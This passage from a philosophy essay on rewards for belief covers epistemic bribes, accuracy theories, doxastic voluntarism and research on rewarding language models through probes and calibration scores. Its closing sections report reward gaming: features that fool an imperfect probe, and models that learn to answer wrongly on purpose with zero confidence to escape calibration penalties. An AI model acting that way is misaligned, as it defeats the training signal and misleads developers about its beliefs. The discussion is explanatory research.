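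Emily can still gain a little accuracy by compromising. Suppose she lowers her credence in the child on the grass to 0.4, which gives each of the others a 0.8 chance of coming out, and she sets her credence that each will come out to 0.8. Her total squared error over the combinations is 1, plus the sum of the squares of her credences, minus twice her credence in the true combination. The sum of the squares is (0.4² + 0.6²) × (0.8² + 0.2²)¹⁰ = 0.52 × 0.68¹⁰, and her expected credence in the true combination is 0.4 × 0.68¹⁰. Her expected total is therefore 1 − 0.28 × 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.994, slightly better than the 0.999 she gets by believing her eyes. So even when we count everything, epistemic consequentialism can still favor doubting what she sees, though not denying it.

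#### Berker and the separateness of propositions

In work from 2013 that Joyce and Weatherson quote, Selim Berker holds that whether a belief leads to true beliefs about *other* claims is irrelevant to its epistemic status, so the size of the bribe doesn't matter. Critics of consequentialism in ethics object similarly to harming one person for the sake of others. On Berker's view, a consequentialist who rejects Emily's bribe because accepting it would reduce overall accuracy rejects it for the wrong reason.

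Joyce and Weatherson answer with another forecast. Bojan thinks the evidence about next week is patchy, so his credence is 0.4 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. Whatever happens, he will score (0.4² + 0.6²) ÷ 2 = 0.26. With credences of 0.5 in each he would score 0.25, so Ankita advises him to change. But the change would make his credence in whichever claim is false less accurate. If trade-offs between claims are always wrong, Bojan can refuse her advice, but Joyce and Weatherson think he clearly shouldn't.

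Bojan's case shows that we can't object to every change that makes one credence worse and the whole set better. It is less effective against Berker's objection to bribes. Bojan's two credences are about the same question, so any evidence for one claim is evidence against the other. Emily's belief about the child on the grass helps her other beliefs only by changing what the other children do. Berker could object to that kind of help and still tell Bojan to take the advice, though he would then need to explain which claims count as separate.

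### Adopting a credence and having it

Konek and Levinstein object to the same feature of the bribe, but they think a theory based on accuracy can explain what is wrong with it. They distinguish the *act* of adopting a credence, which they judge by its consequences, from the *state* of having it, which they judge by how well it fits the world.

They illustrate this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. Even a belief that made itself true would be good because of its accuracy, not its influence.

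To assess an act, Emily asks how accurate her credences would be if she adopted them, taking into account what the children would then do. To assess a state, she asks how well various credences fit the world as her evidence presents it. If she currently trusts what she sees, she gets these results for the eleven claims.

| | Credences that match what she sees | Credences she would have after the bribe |
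|---|---|---|
| As an act | 10/44 | 4/44 |
| As a state | 10/44 | 24/44 |

The last figure is high because, as things stand, there is a child on the grass and each of the others has an even chance of staying indoors. Someone certain that the grass was empty and that all ten others would come out would have an expected total error of 1 + 10 × ½ = 6, and 6 ÷ 11 is 24/44. So Emily should prefer to take the bribe, if accuracy is all she cares about, and should also prefer her present state to the one the bribe would put her in.

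Suppose she takes the bribe anyway. Her evidence now shows that all eleven children are outside or soon will be. Her credences score 4/44, but certainty about all eleven would score 0. Konek and Levinstein say that credences are irrational if the person who holds them ought to regard others as more accurate, so on their view Emily is now irrational. She can't reach the better state by trying to adopt it, because if she became certain of the child on the grass, the others would each have only an even chance of coming out. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality is about which states are good to be in, not about what to do.

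They think assessing the act of deliberately acquiring a credence is a practical matter, even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your credences more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you leave the diary alone.

### Whether the distinction explains anything

Konek and Levinstein treat extra accuracy in other beliefs much as sceptics about wrong-kind reasons treat money, as a reason for the act of acquiring the belief. The terminology is confusing because the ten true beliefs are a *state-given* reason for Emily to deny what she sees, but they count in favour of the *act* of acquiring that belief, not the state of having it.

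The comparison with Emily improves on a simple version of evidentialism, which holds that the right reasons for belief are connected with truth and the wrong ones are practical. Emily's bribe is connected with truth, yet it seems to be the wrong kind of reason. The important difference is in how the truth is connected with the belief. Evidence makes it likely that the belief itself is true, while the bribe makes the belief a means to something else. This suggests that the money isn't what makes the demon's offer odd.

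However, the theory needs a requirement to respect evidence about chances as well as the aim of accuracy. If Emily were certain that the grass was empty and that all the others would come out, she would expect a perfect score by her own credences. To count her as irrational, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that she should estimate accuracy using the chances she knows about, even when her credences differ from them. They say this principle works for the cases they discuss but not for every case. The theory shows how object-given reasons differ from rewards, but doesn't fully explain why rational belief should follow object-given reasons.

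A pragmatist can also accept both calculations. Rinard could say that when we ask what to believe in order to make a decision, we are asking about the act, and that Emily should take the bribe if accuracy matters most to her. Pragmatists who weigh evidence against benefits could count accuracy in her other beliefs as a benefit. Konek and Levinstein don't rule out these responses. They describe Emily as facing a conflict between epistemic and practical rationality, like someone who has strong evidence that their partner is unfaithful but would be better off not believing it.

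In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr raises the opposite worry, that this way of assessing credences is no longer connected to accuracy. If we want our beliefs to be accurate, it is unclear why we should care how accurate some credences would be in a world where nobody has them. After the bribe, Emily rates her credences below others that would be less accurate if she adopted them.

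Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. Suppose you want to give your partner a present that she wants. You could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or you could pay attention to her and buy what you think she already wants. The pill may be more reliable, but it produces the match in the wrong way. Likewise, beliefs should match the world because we have fitted them to the world. The analogy is good, but it works only if we already agree on which should be fitted to which. With presents, we presumably fit the present to the desire because we care about what our partner wants. Someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs has no similar reason to mind how they become accurate, so Carr's question remains.

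### Beliefs that make themselves true

Carr's main example is a credence that affects its own accuracy. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will succeed. With a credence of *x*, your expected squared error is *x* × (1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*) × *x*² = *x*(1 − *x*). This is 0.25 if your credence is 0.5, and 0 if you are certain of success or certain of failure. Someone who treated credences as options and wanted only accuracy would have to be certain, but either certainty would do equally well.

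Carr thinks the evidence doesn't require this. The teacher's statement is no more a sign of success than of failure, and you may have learned from experience that you tend to be unsure about such things. It would also be strange if the same evidence supported certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you will fail, but nothing in between. Carr concludes that having accurate credences and having the credences your evidence supports are different goals, and that rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy.

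Konek and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which a man is about to leap over a chasm, but their view doesn't require him to be certain that he will succeed. Whatever credence he has in success matches his chance of success, so he has no reason to think that another would fit the world better, and on their view every credence is rational. But this seems to allow him to go from being unsure to being certain without learning anything new. Carr points out that *conditionalisation*, the usual rule for updating on evidence, doesn't allow this. If your credence in success was 0.5 on the supposition that the teacher's information was true, it should be 0.5 when you learn that the information is true. If we assess only the state you end up in, we can't fault the change to certainty, because certainty is accurate once you have it.

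Berker has a version of this case that resembles Jane Doe's. A woman will recover from an illness if she believes that she will, but 80% of people with the illness don't recover. Epistemic rationality doesn't seem to require her to believe that she will recover. Konek and Levinstein's theory gives the same result, but it also suggests that if she knew about the effect and did come to believe she would recover, the belief would be rational, because it would fit what she then knew. An evidentialist can say much the same. Before she believes it, she doesn't have enough evidence that she will recover, and afterwards her belief is excellent evidence. So the benefit of a belief may sometimes be hard to separate from evidence for it, though this doesn't help Jane if believing only slightly improves her chances.

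Other credences undermine their own accuracy. In Carr's second example, you will do the handstand if and only if your credence that you will is no more than 0.5. If your credences in success and failure must add up to 1, the best you can do is 0.5 in each, for a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. But if your credence is 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, you will succeed, and your total error will be only 0.25. Michael Caie argued from cases like this in 2013 that credences can be rational even if they break the laws of probability. Konek and Levinstein say that no credence is rational in a similar case, because whichever you have, you ought to think another is more accurate. They compare it to a machine that reads your preferences and always pays more for the button you didn't prefer.

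### Caie's problem of too many options

Bribes and self-defeating beliefs are unusual, so a consequentialist might accept odd results about them. Caie argues in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* that assessing credences by their effects also goes wrong in ordinary cases.

Suppose someone has credences only about whether it is raining. To work out the expected accuracy of adopting a credence of 0.3, this person needs a view about whether it would be raining *if they had that credence*. We normally assume that the weather would be the same. But reasoning alone can't rule out that the weather depends on what this person believes, and they have never considered that possibility, so they have no credence in it. The expected accuracy of adopting 0.3 is then undefined, as is that of infinitely many other credences. Caie argues that a theory which ranks options by expected value can't distinguish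 between these credences, so it has to permit every credence, forbid every credence, or give no verdict on any of them.

It doesn't help to let this person form opinions about how the weather might depend on their credences. Each new claim they consider needs its own credence, which creates more possible sets of credences to assess and more ways the world might depend on them. Caie shows that the person can't have opinions about all of these, however many claims they consider.

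The difficulty doesn't arise for someone who is certain that such strange connections don't exist, as most of us are about the weather. Caie replies that a rational person needn't start with this certainty, and that the consequentialist's rules give someone who lacks it no reason to acquire it. This seems a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to explain rational credence in general. Konek and Levinstein avoid it because they assess states without considering what the world would be like if someone adopted a credence.

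The argument also assumes that each exact credence is a separate option. But Rinard's captains had only two options, believing that the number of stars was even or not believing it, so a pragmatist may be able to compare a few broad options without settling how the world depends on each precise degree of belief. Caie considers this reply and thinks that broader options have undesirable consequences of their own.

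## Whether people and language models can respond to a reward for a mental state

Comparing beliefs as options helps only someone who can adopt the belief that comes out best. Many sceptics about wrong-kind reasons argue that nobody can adopt a belief directly for a reward, and conclude that the reward is no reason to believe. Philosophers have usually defended the first claim with arguments about what belief is, or by inviting readers to try it themselves. Experiments on people and language models now provide some further evidence.

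### Williams on deciding to believe

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that people can't believe things at will. He thinks they can't because beliefs aim at truth, whereas most people's inability to blush at will is an accident of how people are made. A lecture handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), finds two arguments in the passage, one about the moment before you decide to believe something and one about the moment after.

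Williams doubts that, before deciding to believe something, you could think of the state you were setting out to acquire as a belief, since you would be acquiring it regardless of whether it was true. Bennett answers that you could, because people who want to be deluded can plan to give themselves a belief they know is false.

Williams relies more on the moment after. The handout's reconstruction goes roughly like this:

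1. If you can believe at will, you must be able to know that you can.
2. To know this, you must be able to know, of some belief you now hold, that you acquired it at will and still hold it on that basis.
3. If you acquired a belief at will, you acquired it regardless of whether it was true.
4. You can't hold a belief while knowing that you acquired it regardless of its truth and have no better basis for it now.
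5. So you can't believe at will.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), Barbara Winters objected to the first step in 1979, pointing out that you might have the ability without realising it.

Bennett objects to the second step. He imagines a community called Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something and then forget that they did so. They can do this only when they already have some evidence for the belief. When the community paid volunteers to acquire beliefs deeply at odds with everything else they thought, the volunteers always failed. If a friend later tells a Credamite where a belief came from, the Credamite may not believe the friend. A Credamite who does believe the friend usually loses the belief and remembers willing it. So all Credamites know that they sometimes believe at will, but they never know this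 about a particular belief while they still hold it on that basis. The handout compares this to forgetting. You know that you forget things, but you can't identify anything that you have forgotten and still can't remember. The handout also suggests that Williams could reply that forgetting isn't an action, and that perhaps we know what we can do only by knowing what we are doing.

Bennett adds that the argument would rule out too much. Williams accepts that a hypnotist could give you a belief, but if you knew the belief came from a hypnotist, the same difficulty would arise at the fourth step. Williams also argues separately that beliefs about the world must be regularly connected with what we perceive. Bennett agrees that most of them must, but people could still acquire a few at will.

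*Deciding to Believe Redux* defends a revised version of Williams's argument but acknowledges that philosophers widely regard the original as a failure. Winters kept a more modest claim, that you can't think you have a belief that arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth. That claim is more useful to a sceptic than Williams's own conclusion. A Credamite could earn the demon's thousand pounds, but only by forgetting about the money, and the belief would probably disappear if the memory returned. Bennett's story therefore shows that a reward might directly produce a belief, but not that anyone could knowingly keep a belief for the sake of a reward.

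### Deciding, drifting and arranging

The demon's money could get you to believe that the number of stars is even in several ways.

- **Deciding.** You adopt the belief just like that, as you would raise your hand.
- **Drifting.** You want to have the belief, so you pay more attention to evidence for it, or stop looking once you find some. You may not notice that you are doing this.
- **Arranging.** You do something that you expect to give you the belief, such as visiting a hypnotist. Sometimes you can even make the belief true. In an example from Richard Feldman, you can get yourself to believe that your office lights are off by going there and switching them off.

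Philosophers on both sides accept that people's beliefs can drift toward what is rewarded, and that people can arrange to acquire a belief that is rewarded. The argument from what we can respond to relies only on the claim that nobody can believe something for a reward just by deciding to.

*In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* questions whether there is an important difference between deciding to believe something and arranging to believe it. Suppose a pill changes your standards of evidence, so that evidence you already have now convinces you. You would then have formed a belief on purpose, by finding your evidence convincing. Trapped miners whose lives depended on a belief would hardly care that they had changed their standards to get it, even if one might insist that deciding to believe means keeping those standards fixed. This is a good point about whether we can get beliefs that benefit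 us, but it matters less to the sceptic, who can still count the reward as a reason only for taking the pill.

William Alston thought anyone could test the claim that people can't believe something just by deciding to. He asked readers whether they could start believing that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500,000,000, and was sure that he couldn't. Sharon Ryan replies that she couldn't deliberately run over a mother and child for a million dollars either, although she is free to steer her car. So an inability to believe something absurd may show only that the considerations against believing it are overwhelming.

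Cases with less one-sided evidence are fairer tests, but people disagree about what happens in them. The fourteenth-century friar Robert Holcot wrote that everyone knows from experience that they can't choose what to believe when a question is open. Descartes thought experience showed that we can withhold assent from anything that isn't completely certain. More recently, Blake Roeber asks us to imagine walking towards a blurred road sign. At some point your evidence supports believing that it says "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports suspending judgement, and Roeber thinks you can then do either.

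Surveys haven't settled whether people can choose their beliefs. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter found that most non-philosophers said the characters in short stories could choose their beliefs. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt then found that people call a belief "chosen" even when someone acquired it by obviously indirect means. In other studies, people thought they had less control over their own beliefs than others had over theirs, perhaps because people are more aware of their own evidence than of anyone else's.

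### People who profit from persuading others

Some experiments give people a financial reason to be confident and then measure their confidence. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. They told half of them that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were among the top two in their group. Half of each group is in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%.

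People who expected to persuade others gave an average estimate of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the rest. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded one very pessimistic person. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% compared with 54.4%.

Before the face-to-face meetings, participants received feedback that was sometimes wrong, so chance made some more confident than others who had done equally well. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about a third of a point.

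The estimates may not measure belief perfectly. Participants could win €3, and their chance of winning was highest if they reported honestly, but exaggerating cost them very little. Under this kind of scheme, someone whose real estimate is *p* but who reports *r* loses on average €3 × (*r* − *p*)² ÷ 2, or about half a cent for an exaggeration of six percentage points. The listeners' reactions are better evidence that confidence really changed, because the effect remained when the researchers controlled for what participants told the listeners.

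Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele looked for the same effect among experienced debaters in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). Competitions assign debaters to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare without doing research. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters at four competitions just before they spoke. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for instance, they asked debaters whether more than 35% of Britons in a survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

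Debaters on the proposition side gave facts that suited the proposition a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than debaters on the other side did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that the proposition would win most of the debates in other rooms. Their side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gap between the two groups was about 5 points for the facts and 8 points for confidence.

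In two of the competitions, some debaters could win €50 for accuracy and others only €5. The larger prize didn't noticeably reduce the gap in factual beliefs. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if mistakes were expensive, because the prize depended on squared error, as the Brier score does. If each side's estimates were off by 3.5 points, the average cost was 0.035² × €50, or about 6 cents, and the researchers paid for only a few of the answers.

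Both studies rewarded persuasion rather than belief, and the limited evidence on how the beliefs changed suggests drifting. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters working harder on arguments for their own side and not allowing for this when they judged the question. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others became overconfident. When these people could look for information about their own performance, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. As with Jackson's semi-direct control, a sceptic can say that winning is a reason only to look for favourable arguments.

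The size of the effects gives the sceptic a little more support. If people could decide to believe whatever was useful, we might expect some of them to become certain that they were in the top two, but their estimates rose by about six points on average. This is weak evidence, because it may not have occurred to them that confidence would help, and nobody asked them to try to become more confident.

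### Liking a face for a larger circle

Decoded neurofeedback comes closer to rewarding a mental state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers first train a classifier to predict from a scan of someone's brain activity how much they like a face. The person then looks at a face and a circle, and tries to make the circle as large as possible. The circle grows when the classifier detects the pattern the researchers want, but they don't tell the person this. People learn to produce the pattern by trial and error. In 2016 Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues used this method to change how much people liked faces, and found that different patterns in the same brain region could lead to opposite changes.

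This differs from drifting because the participants weren't choosing which evidence to look at, and from visiting a hypnotist because everything they did to enlarge the circle happened in their own heads. So a reward for a mental state can change that state fairly directly.

However, the participants didn't come to like a face *for the reason* that liking it would be rewarded, because they didn't know that liking had anything to do with the circle. The reward reinforced whatever they happened to be doing when the circle grew, much as someone can pick up a habit without noticing. Raz's principle is about responding to a fact as a reason, so it doesn't cover this experiment. Liking a face also differs from believing something, because liking a face for no particular reason isn't a mistake in the way that a false belief is.

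### Claude and the aquariums

We can at least tell a language model what the reward is for. Jack Lindsey did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Lindsey first found the pattern of activations that represents a word such as "aquariums". He then told the model to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely its activations matched the pattern.

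The match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but in both cases it was closer than for other unrelated words. Lindsey then replaced the instruction with "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", and got very similar results. Prompts that only used the word in a positive or negative phrase had much less effect or none. In some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the final layer, so the model represented aquariums without this affecting what it wrote.

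A promised reward can therefore change what a model represents while it writes about something else. But thinking about a topic is more like imagining something than believing a proposition, and on Sharadin's view, a payment is no odder a reason to imagine something than pleasure is. We can therefore learn little about the demon's offer from Lindsey's result.

It is also unclear how much the reward mattered. Lindsey suspects that the models have a general mechanism for marking some parts of a text as worth attending to, which developed because prompts often instruct or encourage them to talk about a topic. If so, the promise of a reward may affect a model in the same way as a request to think about aquariums. Researchers could test this by changing the size of the reward.

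### Scores from a hidden probe

Aoki and colleagues adapted neurofeedback to language models, partly because they doubted an earlier result. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models example sentences labeled by a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. When they told a model to imitate one of the labels, its activations moved in the corresponding direction. But if the examples with one label are all about kindness, a model can succeed by writing, or planning to write, another kind sentence, which requires no control over its activations beyond what comes with choosing its words.

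To rule this out, Aoki and colleagues told models to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition the model received a score and tried to raise it. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the model wasn't told this. In one condition a higher probe reading earned a higher score, in another a lower reading did, and in a third the scores were random. With emotionally neutral sentences, the readings for positive sentiment rose over time under all three kinds of scoring, even random scoring, so a rise alone didn't show that the model was responding to its score.

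Aoki and colleagues mainly compared rewarding high readings with rewarding low ones. They did this for four models, at five layers, using both the probe and the model's own answer to a question such as whether the sentence was true. This gave 40 tests for each kind of sentence. They then repeated the experiment after telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, but not what the probe was for.

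| What the probe measured | Significant tests when the model knew nothing about the score | Significant tests when the model knew that a probe set the score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Truth or falsity | 8 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| All three | 45 of 120 | 38 of 120 |

The models responded to the scores in some settings, but not reliably, and every effect was small, with differences in probe readings of less than half a standard deviation. One model, Qwen3-8B, produced 19 of the 45 significant results, while the larger Qwen3-32B produced only 6.

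The results for truth are the most relevant to belief, but they are also the weakest. Only two of the eight significant results came from the models' own answers about whether a statement was true. The other six were changes in probe readings. Three of those were at the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, so they are hard to interpret as changes in what the model believes.

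Aoki and colleagues say this failure doesn't show that models can't control their activations in this way, though success would have shown that a model could. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the newest dated from 2025. Much stronger models might do better. The models also had to discover what the score rewarded, as people do in neurofeedback. Even if they had succeeded completely, they would have been like the people who learned to like a face without knowing that this enlarged the circle.

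### How much this supports the sceptic

The claim that no possible thinker can believe something directly for a reward depends on arguments like Williams's, and his doesn't succeed. The narrower claim that people can't do this has some experimental support. People seem unable to do it when they try, and when they benefit from holding a belief, their beliefs change only a little, apparently because they attend to different evidence. But none of these experiments offered people money for a belief and asked them to adopt it.

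There may also be exceptions when believing something would make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Rik Peels in which a scientist who can read minds perfectly will give you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will get $10. You will be right whether you believe that you will get the money or that you won't, so you can choose to believe that you will because of the reward. Reisner has a similar case about Alice, who has to predict the number that a machine will display. The machine reads her prediction, *n*, and displays *n*/2 + 1 if *n* is zero or more and *n*/2 − 1 if it is negative. She will be right if she believes that the number will be 2 or that it will be −2, so she could presumably choose 2 if someone offered her money for it.

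As with Berker's patient, the belief will be well supported as soon as you have it. These cases are counterexamples to the claim that a reward can never directly influence which belief someone adopts. They don't show that the demon's offer could do so, because believing that the number of stars is even doesn't make it even. A sceptic could therefore restrict the premise to beliefs that would still lack support once you had them. The argument would then no longer show that rewards are never reasons for belief, but it would still apply to the demon's offer and most other cases that philosophers discuss.

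For language models, the premise is still almost untested. Lindsey told models what the reward was for, but rewarded a thought rather than a belief. Aoki and colleagues included truth among the things they rewarded, but didn't tell the models so. A better test would offer a model a reward for believing a statement that it had no evidence for or against. Researchers could then check whether the model relied on the statement in unrelated tasks, where pretending to believe it would bring no reward. If the model stopped relying on the statement after they withdrew the offer, that would suggest that the reward had sustained the belief as well as caused it.

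## What is rewarded when developers reward an AI system's beliefs or goals

AI developers cannot detect beliefs or goals as reliably as the mind-reading demon who rewards a belief about the stars, or Kavka's error-free brain scanner. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a system's outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program can use only what developers can measure, so developers who want to reward a belief or a goal have to reward some sign of it.

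A training reward could in principle depend on the mental state itself, on behaviour that expresses it, or on a *reading*, which is the developers' estimate of whether the system is in that state.

| The reward depends on | Belief that a statement is false | Goal of helping the user |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The system believes that the statement is false | The system has this goal |
| Behaviour | It tells the user that the statement is false | It does what the user needs |
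| A reading | A probe trained to detect disbelief fires | Someone reviewing its written reasoning concludes that it wants to help |

A single system's internal representations, reports and actions can disagree. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a text maze in which it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and also asked it questions. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. After the model had reasoned about a move, its moves fitted the probes' estimates better than before, but the estimates were less accurate. On positions left out of the probe's training, the probe identified the right square 13% of the time, down from 35%. The researchers also tried to infer from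 the model's moves which positions it preferred. At best, this predicted 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four directions, so developers who rewarded the model for goals estimated in this way would be relying on poor estimates.

### A probe that is usually right

Suppose a probe fires 90% of the time when a state is present and 20% of the time when it is absent, and the system earns one point whenever the probe fires.

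- *With the state*, the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- *Without it*, the expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

Having the state is therefore worth an extra 0.7 points, and other things being equal, training will favour it. But the points depend only on whether the probe fires. Any other feature of the system that makes the probe fire 90% of the time also earns 0.9, and one that makes it fire every time earns 1, which is more than the state earns. With a more accurate probe, a system without the state earns fewer points by accident, but unless the probe is perfect, something else may still earn as much as the state. This resembles bluffing a fallible lie detector in the toxin puzzle, except that the system need not intend to deceive anyone.

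How common the state is when training starts also matters. If it accompanies 100 of the first 1,000 outputs, the probe will fire for about 90 of those and about 180 of the other 900. Two-thirds of the points will then go to outputs without the state, even though an output with the state is four and a half times as likely to earn one.

### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to reduce *hallucinations*, the false claims that a language model makes up, in long answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B. They had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts, so they wouldn't have to pay for a search every time. They estimate that the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the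 judge and about $3,800 with the probes.

One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When a claim looks like a hallucination, Gemma writes a passage that keeps, retracts or corrects it. A retraction probe or a correction probe then estimates the probability that the passage has dealt with the mistake. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. It applies only to these passages, not to the original answers or any belief behind them.

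The researchers also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed each passage, rather than on the Gemma they were training. It is as if the demon paid you for what you wrote, and decided how much by scanning someone else's brain while they read it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one model writes training tasks and a probe on a frozen model scores them. In both cases, the probe doesn't read the activations of the model being trained, so that model can increase its reward only by changing what it writes. So although Goodfire's probes read something like a belief, the researchers used them to reward behaviour.

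The readings were good but fallible. One correction that Gemini judged a failure scored 0.785 out of 1 on the correction probe. The method cut hallucinations by 58%, but only when the probes kept running after training, corrections were inserted into each answer as Gemma wrote it, and the best of 32 attempts was chosen each time. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from the inserted passages' effect on the rest of the answer, and 13 from the mistakes those passages addressed. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, already reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

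The other 10 points came from the trained Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place, even though the researchers had rewarded only retractions and corrections. Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it wasn't simply saying less. It may have become more cautious about what it asserted, or its beliefs may have changed, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

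### Rewarding confidence and rewarding accuracy

The demon rewards one fixed belief regardless of the evidence, but developers can instead reward a system for having the credence its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that an answer is right. The table compares a reward based on the Brier score with two bonuses for confidence.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward: minus the squared error | Expected reward: the stated confidence | Expected reward: the stated confidence if right, minus it if wrong |
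|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |

The best report is 0.7 only under the squared error. Under either bonus, the best report is certainty, even though one of the bonuses becomes a penalty when the answer is wrong. If developers combine the two kinds of reward by subtracting the squared error and adding a fifth of the stated confidence, the best report falls between the two, at 0.8.

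Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four bonuses for confidence. They trained a small language model to write programs, and rewarded it for being certain about each successive token (piece of text), whether or not the program worked. With one of these rewards, the share of problems solved peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps of training and then stalled or fell. With another, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Ordinary training, which rewards programs that pass tests, reached 15.4% by step 100. By step 100, all four bonuses had made the model much more certain and had cut its responses from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for other rewards of this kind, and attributes the early gains to models already being more confident when they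 were right. A bonus for confidence can therefore help for a while, but only because confidence and accuracy happen to go together.

#### Honest confidence and deliberate mistakes

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage honesty about confidence either, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared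 with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The two models were about equally accurate, at 62% and 63%.

If developers subtracted the squared error of a model's stated confidence and gave nothing for correctness, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the squared error can count for as much as a correct answer, but no more, before deliberate mistakes can earn more than honest attempts. If the squared error counts double, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while a deliberate mistake gets zero. They found that training on ordinary datasets with badly balanced rewards can produce this behaviour.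 This resembles Emily's bribe, because the model makes its credence more accurate by changing the facts that the credence is about.

Even a well-balanced reward is given for the confidence a model states, so the model could learn to state better numbers without any change in its credences. Damani and colleagues' results count a little against the idea that this is all that happened. Given one right and one wrong answer, their model stated higher confidence in the right one 69% of the time. A simple probe on the model trained only for correctness would have picked out the right answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. So the training seems to have done more than teach the model to report information that was already easy to read from its activations, though a better probe might have found more.

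### Beliefs that a simulator can check

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained AI agents to gather enough evidence before answering. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and before each action the agent writes down which cups it still considers possible. Suppose it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, so cups 2 and 4 are now equally likely to hide it. A simulator calculates these probabilities from what the agent has seen and scores its next action against them. Lifting either remaining cup scores 0, while answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there.

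Rewarding an agent for true beliefs would not have the same effect. A judge who knew where the cylinder was might score the agent by the fraction of its listed cups that were correct. The honest list, cups 2 and 4, would score ½. Listing only cup 4 would score 1 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages ½, so guessing would not lower the agent's average score.

A different way of scoring true beliefs avoids this problem. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes a reward based on the probability a model gives to the true answer, so the reward depends on the state of the model being trained. If a step changes this probability from *b* to *b*′, the reward is log(*b*′/*b*). Suppose a model started with ½ for each cup and moved to 0.99 for cup 4 without any new evidence. It would gain log(0.99/0.5) = 0.68 if it was right and lose 3.91 if it was wrong,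 for an average loss of about 1.6. So although the reward is for confidence in the truth, a model does best on average when its probabilities match its evidence.

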